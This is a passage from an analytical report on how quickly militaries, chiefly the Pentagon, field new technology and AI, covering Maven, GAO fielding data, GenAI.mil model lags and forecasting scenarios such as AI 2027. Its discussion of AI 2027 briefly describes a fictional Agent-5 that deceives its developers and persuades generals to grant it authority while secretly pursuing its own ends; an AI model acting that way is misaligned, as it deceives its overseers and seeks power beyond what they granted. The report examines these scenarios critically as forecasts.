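Maven looks like the best real-world candidate for bootstrapping, because the military added frontier models to a platform it already had. The project began in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. Maven's computer vision finds and labels possible targets in satellite images and drone video. In November 2024, Palantir announced it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Claude later powered Maven's language tools.

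The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. This implies a doubling roughly every seven months. In March, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a programme of record, meaning a formal programme with its own place in the budget. The deputy secretary wrote in a memo that this would provide stable funding, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). From 1 October, the Marine Corps offered accounts to personnel at every level of the commands it covers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

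The best-known figures about Maven concern targeting:

- An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000.
- In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.
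- Sankar says that 1,000 strikes in a day used to require two weeks of planning by 50 people and now take one person four hours.

The gain is fiftyfold for targets per day and a hundredfold for staff. The largest estimate, about a thousandfold for working time, relies on vendor figures from Sankar and assumes that two weeks means ten eight-hour days. None of these estimates measures accuracy. In the last published test, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Processing capacity also isn't the same as military effect. The 13,000 strikes in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign average about 340 a day, far below 5,000, and Steckler notes that they brought no strategic success.

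Even a true thousandfold gain in targeting, though, would show only that Maven speeds up operations. Bootstrapping requires Maven, or some other AI in service, to speed up the fielding of later systems. A targeting cell that works 50 times as fast does not shorten an engineer's wait for a security authorization.

Maven's record of fielding new components is weak evidence that adoption lags shrink as they do in the model. Seven years passed between the start of the project and the announcement about Claude, less than 16 months between that announcement and the start of the war with Iran, in which the military used Claude, and about seven months between the order to drop Claude and the end of its use. These intervals get shorter, but the first isn't an adoption lag, since nobody could have fielded Claude in 2017. The last includes the removal of Claude as well as the installation of other models,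 which a direct order and wartime urgency helped.

Reuse of the platform probably explains more of the shortening than AI does. Stanley says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, which leaves fewer connections to rebuild when a new model arrives. Besides a connection, Claude needed access to a classified environment, where Scientific American describes it as sitting "on top" of existing software in tightly controlled areas. Anthropic was the first AI company to get through the Pentagon's hurdles for working there, and later companies had to get through them too.

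A few of Maven's functions are closer to process work. One uses a language model to help with the notoriously slow process of approving requests to share intelligence with allies. Stanley also wants to use Maven for budgeting, supply and readiness data, all of which matter when a military fields new equipment. If these tools save officials time, the effect should appear in programmes unrelated to Maven. The most useful test would compare offices that received AI tools early with similar offices that received them late, working on the same kind of system under the same rules. If the early offices don't field equipment any sooner, then Maven has sped up how the US military fights but not how it adopts new technology.

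## What measured fielding times show

The examples so far have assumed ten years of process work, which is reasonable for a major American weapon. The best data come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, puts the expected time from programme start to a first usable capability at just over 12 years. GAO's figure a year earlier was almost 12, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Defense Acquisition Reform*. Language models now reach the Pentagon within months of release, and in one case on the same day.

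### Major weapons programmes

GAO measures from the start of a programme to initial operational capability, which is close to first fielding and usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. The adoption lag, which starts when the technology becomes available, could be shorter or longer than GAO's 12 years. Many programmes begin before their technology works, so part of the 12 years is invention. Others begin long after the technology worked somewhere else, and GAO's figure excludes that wait.

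Of the 75 major programmes in the portfolio, 43 have reached initial capability, after an average of 132 months. Another 17 have not, and are expected to take 149 months on average. The remaining 15 have no date or a classified one. Weighting the two averages by the number of programmes gives 137 months, or 11.4 years, so the headline figure seems to describe the programmes that have not yet reached initial capability.

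The 149-month figure is a forecast and is probably too low. In the past year, eight programmes postponed events such as operational tests or production reviews without moving the date of initial capability, and GAO expects more delays. Cancelled programmes also have no completed lag to include in the average. The Army ended its M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a new control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion.

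These averages provide almost no evidence of whether AI is speeding up fielding. A programme that finished in 2025 after 11 years began in 2014, and people did most of the work before useful AI existed. Suppose AI doubled process speed everywhere at the start of 2025. A ten-year programme that began at the start of 2016 would have had one year of work left, which would now take six months, so its total lag would fall by only 5%.

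GAO's data are more useful for judging a change of rules. The Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway is a fast track for systems that it can prototype or field within five years. The F-15EX fighter entered it with mature technology and reached full-rate production within that limit. The B-52 bomber's new engines started on the same track and now need 14 years to reach initial capability. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered with immature technology, and GAO sees growing evidence that the pathway doesn't deliver usable equipment any faster. The comparison between the two aircraft isn't entirely fair, since the F-15EX updates a fighter from the 1970s, but it suggests that AI could save more time by helping engineers get the technology to work than by speeding up contracting.

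### From 16 years to two weeks

Individual systems vary far more than the averages do. The dates in this table come from Steckler.

| System | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD missile defence | Contract, 1992 | First fielding, 2008 | 16 years |
| MQ-8C unmanned helicopter | Contract, 2012 | Clearance for operations, 2019 | 7 years |
| F-16 fighters for Ukraine | US agreement, May 2023 | First arrivals, August 2024 | 15 months |
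| LUCAS attack drone | Contract, summer 2025 | Use in combat | Under a year |
| Unmanned systems in Ukraine | Start of testing | Approval | As little as two weeks |

THAAD began testing three years after its contract, and the MQ-8C first flew one year after its own, so most of each system's lag came after testing began. Much of that time went into fixing faults. THAAD failed its tests for years, and its manufacturer, Lockheed, blamed rushed development and poor quality control when it spoke to Congress. The MQ-8C began as an urgent request in 2011, but accidents grounded the fleet in 2020, a year after its clearance, and the Navy decided in 2024 to give it up.

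LUCAS is the best American evidence for a short lag. Its maker may have as few as 15 employees, and the contract was worth only $30 million. But the drone is a copy of Iran's Shahed, which Russia was already using against Ukraine in autumn 2022. The United States took more than three years from then to use its copy in combat, and moved quickly only after someone had decided to buy it.

Ukraine's testing and approval used to take one to two years on average. The apparent speed-up of 26 to 52 times compares that average with a new best case of two weeks, and it covers only one step of the process. During the same war, Ukraine needed 15 months to get its first F-16s and several more before it could fly them consistently. A soldier told Steckler that his side simply stops using a new system when it goes wrong, which nobody can do with a fighter jet.

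Cheap drones aren't always fielded quickly either. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months through its Replicator initiative. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered hundreds. Two officials who worked on the initiative blamed bureaucracy. Because the money came through the military services, the team had to use the services' existing contracts, and separate offices managed the Switchblade drone and its munition.

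### Language models

A military can receive a new language model over a network, without any manufacturing, but adoption has still been slow. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and the Air Force opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the military's unclassified network, 19 months later, in June 2024. The department-wide portal GenAI.mil followed in December 2025 with Google's Gemini.

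| Model or product | Public release | On a US military platform | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot like ChatGPT (NIPRGPT) | November 2022 | June 2024, as an experiment | About 18 months |
| ChatGPT itself | November 2022 | 31 August 2026 | 45 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026, as a preview | April 2026, after several weeks of preview access | About two months, less for the preview |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | None |
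| GPT-5.4 | June 2026 or earlier | 31 August 2026 | At least two months |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | By 31 August 2026 | Promised "soon" on 31 August | Unknown |

Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) gives the April date for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google employee Joshua Marcuse is the source for the same-day release of Gemini 3.5 Flash. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* gives the OpenAI versions. Except for NIPRGPT, the table uses the date each model arrived on GenAI.mil. Some offices may have had the same models earlier through their own contracts.

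The table lists the 31 August launch twice, with two different lags. The military took 45 months to offer a popular product to everyone, and the model was at least two months old at launch. The model's age matters more for the capability gap.

OpenAI's launch on GenAI.mil was delayed, while Google delivered a new model on the same portal in the same months without delay. OpenAI announced its product on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. In June someone involved told Defense One (2026) to expect news in early July, but ChatGPT launched at the end of August, 203 days after the announcement. Officials had the same AI to help them with both companies, so its capability can't explain the difference. Google probably moved faster because its product was already on the platform, though contract terms may also have delayed OpenAI, and two companies are too few to be sure.

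### Has the Pentagon met its 30-day target?

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026), tells its AI office in its January strategy to set up a schedule with vendors "that enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The department met this target for Gemini 3.5 Flash but missed it for GPT-5.4.

A contract that allows delivery within 30 days might satisfy the memo's wording even if nobody delivers, and the memo makes this speed a main criterion for future purchases, not a condition of existing ones. But the strategy is more ambitious than a portal for office workers. It calls for frequent updates across all echelons and for models on GenAI.mil at every classification level, while ChatGPT and Grok are approved there only for sensitive unclassified work. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*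 (2026) notes that this is the department's third AI strategy in as little as four years, so the order itself is weak evidence of a new pace.

Most of the lags in the table measure the adoption of office software, and Claude's use in Maven is the main exception. The uses people describe for GenAI.mil's models are filling in travel forms, reconciling supply records and responding to contracting opportunities. OpenAI and Pentagon officials don't want the models used in combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), and OpenAI says ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power for that.

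The portal gained its 1.7 million users in under nine months. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* describes them as unique users, who may include people who have logged in only once, so the figure measures access better than reliance.

### Is AI escaping the old lag?

There is a good argument that weapons programmes are the wrong comparison for AI. Companies develop frontier models with their own money and for other customers, so the military skips the years of development that GAO counts. The models need no production line, and a new version can replace the old one without a new programme. Many users have already learned to use similar models at home. On this view, the 12-year average applies to ships and aircraft but not to AI, which is already on a commercial schedule.

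For general-purpose models on unclassified networks, the argument is mostly right. The history of American weapons has no precedent for a release to consumers and soldiers on the same day. The argument is much weaker for AI inside a drone or a missile, because someone still has to build the rest of the machine, and Steckler finds that small drones can't carry enough computing power for the better models. He accepts that software-only tools are easier to build and scale, but expects them to run into technical limits, institutional inertia and integration problems too.

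The argument also does not support a model in which the lag falls because AI gets better. If commercial development and delivery over a network fully explain the shorter lag for software, the lag fell once, when the military started buying software this way, and further progress in AI will not shorten it again.

### Too many causes at once

Some fielding times fell between 2022 and 2026 as AI improved enormously, but other changes in those years could shorten lags without AI doing any process work. There was a major war in Ukraine and another with Iran. The Pentagon abolished its formal requirements system and gave new portfolio executives control over whole groups of programmes. Congress passed parts of two procurement reform bills. Drones became much cheaper, and one Ukrainian company now sells an AI guidance module for $300. Steckler attributes Ukraine's two-week approvals to existential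 need and to systems cheap enough to abandon.

A shift towards software can lower the average lag even if no system arrives sooner. Suppose a military runs nine hardware projects that take 11 years each and one software project that takes one year, for an average of ten years. If it later runs five of each and the durations stay the same, the average falls to six years.

The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office show how hard it is to isolate the effect of even one cause on fielding times. By Steckler's count, the office lost nearly 74% of its staff, and its budget fell by 80%. Suppose testing takes up two of ten years of process work, and the cuts lead officials to do half as much of it. The lag would fall to nine years, and an observer who credited AI would wrongly conclude that it had made the process 11% faster.

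The cuts could just as well lengthen the lag. US law still requires weapons to be field-tested under realistic combat conditions, so a smaller office may have the same work to do. In the extreme case where testing time depends entirely on the office's staff numbers, two years of testing would become 7.7 and the lag would rise to almost 16 years. The real effect should be far smaller, because the services do much of their own testing. But nobody can tell whether the cuts have hidden a benefit from AI or shortened the lag in a way that could be mistaken for one without knowing how much testing was dropped and how much was delayed.

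Less testing can also shorten the measured fielding time by leaving work until after a system is fielded. Limited early tests left the Switchblade unprepared for electronic jamming in Ukraine. In the Second World War, the United States rushed B-29 bombers into production and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy. Judged by fielding date alone, such systems count as early successes. Measuring the time until units can use a system reliably would be fairer, but it would require a definition of "reliably".

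AI progress may have helped cause some of the policy changes. The January strategy cites the speed of commercial AI to justify its urgency, and says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Better AI may shorten the lag by frightening or exciting officials into waiving requirements. That would be a real effect of AI capability, but it would reduce the amount of process work without changing how fast the rest gets done. The effect is also limited, because an official can waive a given requirement only once, while a better assistant could keep speeding up whatever work remains.

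### Which barriers could better AI lower?

Steckler's eight barriers help separate the work that AI might do from the parts of the lag that depend on other things. The middle column summarizes his judgements. He mostly doesn't discuss whether better AI would shorten each delay, so the last column is an inference from the kind of work involved.

| Barrier | Steckler's judgement | Could better AI shorten it? |
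|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Nearly solved for large aircraft, hard for small drones | Yes, though batteries and sensors need physical experiments |
| Cultural inertia | Could take years; war speeds it up | Only indirectly, by being useful |
| Bureaucratic processes | Hard to judge, with decades of failed reform | Yes for paperwork, less for decisions |
| Political obstacles | Weak for procurement reform, but Congress can always block funding | Hardly |
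| Industrial challenges | Mixed; some shortages would outlast even a total war | Slowly, through better design and automation |
| Testing and evaluation | Unavoidable and slow, but adjustable to the system | Partly, through simulation and analysis |
| Integration | Can take months or years even in wartime | Yes for software, partly for training |
| Oversight | Binding in the near term, but flexible if leaders choose | Little while a human must approve |

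Bureaucracy contains the most work that language models already do well, so an effect should show up there first. It is also the barrier that the Pentagon is changing most by order, and staff cuts make AI's effect even harder to isolate. The department lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025, and most of the programmes that GAO questioned reported workforce problems and unfilled posts. If AI only makes up for people who have left, process speed may stay at one even though AI is contributing.

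AI could run far more trials on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a system that updates with data from the real one, than testers could run in the field. But only four of the 48 programmes that GAO examined were developing or planning a full digital twin. Steckler thinks that even in a total war, no commander will field equipment that puts their own troops at unacceptable risk, so some real trials will remain.

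Progress in AI may even make the industrial barrier worse, because the spending that improves AI can lengthen the wait for ships. Blue Water Autonomy, a start-up that builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders now compete with AI data centres for production lines at Caterpillar, because both need the same engines.

Oversight mostly slows missions after a system is in service, so it falls partly outside the adoption lag. But it shows how little some delays depend on technology. Pilots told Steckler that permission to fire took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The rules had become stricter over that time, while aircraft and communications hadn't become worse.

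### How to isolate the effect of AI

Researchers could follow successive models through the same military, perhaps starting with GenAI.mil, where the platform and type of product stay roughly constant. For each model, they would need the dates of public release, submission for approval, approval and first use. Some of these data should exist, because the January strategy requires monthly reports on deployment speed for its priority projects, including GenAI.mil. Staff experience would confound the comparison, since staff gain experience while AI improves and their tenth approval would probably go faster than their first even without AI. Comparing a new vendor's first model with an established vendor's fifth in the same month would give some idea of how much experience and existing approvals matter.

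Another comparison follows one model into several militaries. The product and release date are then the same for every country, so differences in lag come from the institutions. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would be best, because no vendor can delay one customer. The comparison can help show how AI affects the adoption process only if some militaries gave their procurement and security staff AI tools earlier than others, since frontier capability is the same for everyone.

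Suppose that one military's lag falls from 12 months to six after its staff get such tools, while a similar military without them goes from ten months to eight. If the second military's 20% fall measures changes that affected both, the tools raised process speed by a factor of

$$\frac{8/10}{6/12} = 1.6.$$

That result would be convincing only if the two lags had moved together beforehand. A military that adopts AI early may do everything quickly, or may expect a war.

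The Pentagon's break with Anthropic provides a way to test the effect of removing an AI tool. Officials withdrew Claude because of a dispute over its permitted uses, not because of how fast any office was working. If offices that had relied on it for process work slowed down compared with offices that used other models, that would be fairly good evidence that the AI had been helping. The test is imperfect because some people apparently kept using Claude, and because changing tools also causes delays.

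The cleanest design would randomize individual steps. Security offices handle many authorization packages, so the Pentagon could assign some at random to teams with AI and others to teams without. Taking logarithms of $L = W/s$ gives

$$\ln L = \ln W - \ln s.$$

Random assignment makes the average amount of work about the same in each group, so the difference in average $\ln L$ measures the difference in process speed. A third group using last year's model would show whether more capable AI helps more than less capable AI, which must be known to model lag as a function of capability.

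Such a trial could be fairly small. If the standard deviation of $\ln L$ is 0.5, an invented but plausible value, the trial would need about 79 packages per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 20% cut in time at the 5% significance level. GAO's whole portfolio has only 75 major programmes, fewer than one group would need. The trial would have to time the work directly, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's developers did. It should also record errors that appear after approval, in case the AI-assisted teams are faster only because they check less.

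Queues could also make AI look more useful than it is. If the same official reviews every package, those prepared with AI may arrive first and delay the others. The trial would then show a large gain that would disappear once every team had AI.

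## What AGI scenarios assume about military fielding

The Pentagon takes about 12 years to bring a major weapon to a first usable capability. In several well-known scenarios of advanced AI, new weapons appear within a year or two of the AI that designs them. The scenarios rarely state this lag, so readers have to infer it from the time between the AI's creation and its first military effect.

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is the easiest scenario to put dates on because it goes month by month. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose systems run from Agent-1 to Agent-5, and a Chinese rival called DeepCent. After October 2027 the story splits into a "race" ending, in which OpenBrain keeps using an AI that may be deceiving it, and a "slowdown" ending, in which the company goes back to a safer AI.

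### Slow offices and fast hackers

In the scenario, the Department of Defense hires OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement slow integration. This is close to assuming a fixed lag. The assumption overstated the delay for office software, since by then the real Pentagon had put a new model on GenAI.mil on the day of its release. It may prove more accurate for command and control. In the scenario's August 2027, the President is still asking whether it is safe to connect OpenBrain's systems to command and control networks. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the military has tried older models for data analysis and surveillance but has not connected the latest ones. Agent-3 dates from March, so its lag in command and control is already five months and still growing.

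Fielding is much faster in cyber operations. In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials in February 2027, a month after it appears in the story, and the President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent that same month. If the attackers used Agent-2, which the scenario leaves open, the lag was about a month.

In AI 2027, the first American cyberattacks on China do no serious immediate damage, because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. In the scenario's slowdown ending, the two sides are still in a cyber deadlock in December 2027. By February 2028, hundreds of thousands of American AI agents are slowing Chinese AI progress by 40%. A year passes between the first attacks and a large effect, even though fielding took almost no time. China's defences cause this delay, so faster procurement would not have shortened it.

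In the scenario, officials also shorten the process without AI. In May 2027 the defence contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months, and most employees do. Kane and Chaudhry estimate that an engineer usually waits most of a year for a clearance. A government can do this today by giving one company priority, though probably not for every company at once.

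### What a six-month lead is worth

In AI 2027, fictional defence officials wonder in August 2027 whether AI could be so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Neither ending resolves the question. China is two months behind in August. It is three months behind in November in the race ending, and has caught up by December in the slowdown ending.

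OpenBrain's AI is then making algorithmic progress 25 times as fast as people could alone, so a six-month lead would be worth 12.5 years of algorithmic progress at the human pace. That might well decide a contest between hackers. For anything a military has to adopt first, the lead also depends on both sides' lags. If one side leads by $\ell$ in frontier AI and takes $L_1$ to field it, while the other takes $L_2$, the lead in fielded AI is

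$$\ell + L_2 - L_1.$$

A six-month lead in AI capability becomes a six-month lead in fielded systems if both militaries take equally long to adopt the technology, however long that is. If the leader takes eight months and the follower takes two, the lead disappears. A scenario in which a short lead decides a war therefore depends on an assumption about how the two militaries' adoption lags compare. AI 2027 treats the lags as roughly equal.

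The lead can also shrink while AI is speeding up the work. The earlier illustration had ten years of process work, with process speed doubling every year. If both sides use the same AI and one starts six months later, it finishes only about four weeks later. If each side depends on its own AI and the follower's is six months behind, the follower finishes a full six months later. AI 2027 is closer to the second case, because both governments guard their best models. It would be closer to the first if China could keep stealing US models, as it steals Agent-2.

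### Car factories and robot armies

AI 2027 defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the scenario's race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 with Agent-5. Senior military leaders can consult copies of Agent-5 on specially secured computers that same month, so the lag between its arrival and its use as a military adviser is about a month.

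Weapons take longer to field, with an implied lag of up to a year for the first production and between one and two years for the new arsenals. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and promises weapons that can resist "whatever China can produce within a few months". "Within a few months" could refer to when the American weapons will be ready or to when China could produce its own. Some of the new factories make weapons that year, and by 2029 both countries have insect-sized drones that poison soldiers, new nuclear missiles and better interceptors.

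Despite its name, the slowdown ending of AI 2027 has the military fielding new weapons sooner than the race ending does. In February 2028, an AI called Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and the President decides to try to beat China outright. Robot design then proceeds at superhuman speed, and the delay comes from buying equipment, assembling machines and moving them. Superintelligence follows in April. By May, three months after Safer-3 and one month after superintelligence, factories are producing drones and missiles, and the Pentagon gets priority for the new robots. The President's decision seems to affect these dates more than the exact level of AI does, although the race ending is also told in less detail, which may explain part of the difference.

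Some military uses in the scenario don't require manufacturing new hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland list five ideas for what Agent-5 might offer the military. In three of them, Agent-5 itself does the work of intelligence analysis, command and control, or espionage. The other two require hardware: a few thousand undersea drones that find and follow nuclear submarines, and small attack drones that spies smuggle to within a few kilometres of their targets.

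For hardware, AI 2027 relies on an analogy with the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts converting factories in February 2028, and production is projected to reach a million robots a month by mid-year. At one robot per car, that would take the capacity of the entire American car industry, so the robots must be easier to build than cars or the new factories must multiply very quickly.

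Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast as people did in that war, though they say they are very uncertain. If a wartime conversion took ten months, for example, the superintelligences would need two, so factories that began converting in February 2028 would be ready in April. This is consistent with the drones appearing in May.

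It fits much less well with everything else a new weapon needs. At a process speed of five, GAO's 12 years become 2.4. To field a weapon in one year, a military would have to drop seven of the 12 years of work. To field it in three months, it would have to drop all but 15 months of work. These figures are illustrative, and a peacetime average probably overstates the time needed by a country that thinks it may be about to lose a war. The scenario also gives reasons to expect less work. Special economic zones waive the usual rules, AI does the design almost at once, and in the race ending commanders accept taking humans out of the loop, which leaves fewer crews to train.

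However, neither ending mentions field trials. This is the biggest gap in the account, because the factory analogy comes from the Second World War, when the B-29 was rushed into service and suffered engine failures. Superintelligent designers might make fewer mistakes, but they would still be building machines of a kind nobody had used, with parts from newly converted factories.

The robot army of May 2028 is also much smaller than human armies, so its appearance is first fielding rather than diffusion. If factories made a million robots a month and one in ten were a weapon, it would take 13 months to match the approximately 1.3 million Americans on active duty. In the story, a July treaty slows the build-up long before then.

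Even these short lags leave a large capability gap. By May 2028, AI has made "decades of design progress" on the robots. If that means 20 years of progress since February, a robot built to a February design is 20 years behind the newest design when it leaves the factory in May.

AI 2027 assumes that some institutions speed up more than others. In its race ending, new medicines pass through the American drug regulator faster than ever but still "excruciatingly" slowly, in the same year that the military waives its red tape. The AI is equally capable in both places, but military leaders believe they can't wait. The scenario therefore most closely matches a threshold model, in which the lag falls only once there is both capability and permission. There is also some bootstrapping, since officials trust Agent-5 with more as it proves useful, and robots help build the factories that make more robots.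 Unusually, Agent-5 itself persuades the generals to give permission, while secretly working for its own ends.

### When the dates slip

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their timelines later. When they published AI 2027, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were already somewhat later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median timeline for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer.

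These revisions concern AI capability and don't change the fielding times. The lags might still change, although the simplest reading keeps them the same and only moves the whole story later. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that if superhuman coders came later, the steps after them would take longer too. The story allows nine months to get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, but the team thinks the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower, which would stretch those nine months to almost four years. AI would then speed up processes more gradually, which would lengthen the lag, but the Pentagon would have years to prepare its data, networks and rules, which would shorten it.

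*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the same team, proposes a future the team would prefer rather than one it forecasts. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The proposal resembles Davidson's suggestion of delaying rapid progress until procurement is ready. Under Plan A, a weapons programme that began in 2026 and took GAO's 12 years would enter service in 2038, two years before superintelligence, even without help from AI.

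### Aschenbrenner's lead of one to three years

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) gives the leader more time. He suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of technology. For a two-year lead to be worth that much, technology would have to advance 10 to 15 times as fast as it used to, which is still slower than Davidson's thirtyfold progress.

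Aschenbrenner does not give a separate fielding time. His forecast can hold even if fielding is slow, provided it is just as slow for the rival. It fails if the leader's slower fielding cancels its lead, as would happen if America were two years ahead but China's military fielded new technology two years faster. He argues that companies may get little from AI until it can integrate itself, which suggests a threshold model for military fielding too. But applying his argument to militaries means assuming that the same AI would also get through testing, security approval and the training of units.

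Aschenbrenner could reply that the first decisive uses would be in software. AI 2027 describes a similar scenario, in which cyber operations start almost immediately but take a year to have much effect against an opponent who expected them.

### Adoption as a task for policy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats the lag as something governments can choose to shorten. Its proposals for military strength include securing drone supplies and carefully bringing AI into command and control. This view doesn't imply a specific number or curve for the lag. In this report's terms, a government can waive some process work or pay for more process speed, so two countries with the same AI could have very different lags.

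The strategy is better known for its account of deterrence. As Pruet and colleagues summarize it, rivals could not accept the threat that one state might dominate all others or lose control of its AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to respond by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Rivals could sabotage a project before it produced any weapons, so the date that matters for this kind of deterrence is when the capability arrives, or even earlier.

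In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, China is already considering war in December 2027 because it expects to fall behind. At that point, US and Chinese AI are about equally capable and nobody has built a robot army. AI can thus change military decisions before any military has adopted it, and even an accurate measure of adoption lag would give the wrong date for that effect.

### Organizations that set the pace

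*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for long lags. It distinguishes four stages that move at different speeds: inventing better AI methods, developing products, first adopting those products, and spreading them through the economy. Laboratories can improve AI methods every month, but people still have to learn new ways of working, firms have to reorganize, and laws have to change. On this view, AI transforms the economy over decades, even if the capabilities come quickly.

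"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate when its developer tested it but missed about two thirds of cases in use. Nobody could have learned this without trying the tool in real hospitals, and dangerous tools can't be tried quickly and widely. A better model would probably miss fewer cases, but it would still need the same slow testing. In the models used here, this is a lag with a high floor, and for the most dangerous uses it comes close to a fixed lag.

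Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because so much of it is classified. Applying their argument to armed forces is therefore an inference. It may apply because weapons are among the most dangerous products, and militaries are large, rule-bound organizations that train people for years. But a government can waive its own rules, doesn't need to make a profit, and may fear defeat more than accidents. Ukraine, for example, approved some drones in two weeks because waiting was more dangerous than using a bad one.

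A more general reply is that their evidence comes from tools people had to learn to use. Advanced AI might be able to redesign a factory itself, which electric motors could not do. In AI 2027, AIs do this by watching each factory worker through a camera and explaining exactly how to install each piece of equipment. In that case, the AI does most of the learning and reorganizing that used to take people decades.

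Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that somebody must first decide to let the AI run the factory, and that an organization makes that decision at its own pace. AI 2027 assumes that an arms race and an AI with superhuman lobbying skill overcome this obstacle. Without at least one of these, its dates would be hard to defend. The disagreement is therefore about both what AI will be able to do and how readily people in charge will hand over authority to it. Past technologies offer little evidence on the second question because none of them could ask for authority.

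Richard Danzig is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, because he thinks assimilation decides the military impact of AI. Pruet and colleagues interviewed him and other national security experts, who often called adoption the decisive factor. One interviewee thought officials had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral" belief in it. If so, a frightening demonstration might shorten the lag more than any improvement in drafting contracts.

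Pruet and colleagues write that much of the argument about when far more capable AI will arrive has come down to whether it will take two years or ten, and that both are very short compared with the time international security institutions take to change. This implies a lag of well over a decade for those institutions, though it does not imply the same lag for any one weapon. It also implies that better AI forecasts would hardly change what governments should do now.

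The history of encryption shows that institutions can take a long time to act even with plenty of warning. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break common codes. The US standards agency announced a competition to find replacements in 2015, 21 years later. Even if trusted replacements had been ready quickly, organizations would have needed many more years to adopt them. The change may have been less urgent because nobody had a quantum computer that could break the codes. But slow adoption today could still expose secrets much later, since an adversary can store encrypted messages and read them once it has such a computer.

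### RAND's two sides

Sarma and colleagues at RAND don't choose between rapid diffusion, in which AI speeds up its own deployment, and slow diffusion, in which institutions hold it back. They cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date is 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the 69-year gap a kind of adoption lag and support the slow scenario. This is probably a misreading, because the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. Most of the gap seems to come from asking about "tasks" in one question and "occupations" in the other. The same gap was 104 years one year earlier, which is another reason not to use either figure to estimate a military lag.

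Sarma and colleagues' advice to planners fits a threshold model better than a smooth one. They want governments to prepare plans in advance and set clear triggers for reassessing them, such as AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own or AI that automates more than half of AI research. The reported time horizon of about a work week is not far short of the first trigger. They add that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, in which case events might overtake much of the preparation. A military with a 12-year process would certainly be overtaken if it began only when a trigger was met.

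### Gradual and abrupt progress

Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases for how AI capability responds to resources. In the first, capability improves gently as developers devote more computing power and other resources to it, which they illustrate with AI as a "normal technology." In the second, it improves abruptly, so a small lead in reaching some level of capability could be decisive. Between the two is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas such as cybersecurity. The limiting cases are easy to confuse with slow and rapid adoption, but any of the three could go with a long or short adoption lag.

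In one analysis, whether a country that is permanently behind in AI would attack the leader depends on how suddenly the benefits of AI arrive. If they arrive gradually, the lagging country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they arrive abruptly, it may prefer to strike before the leader gains a decisive advantage.

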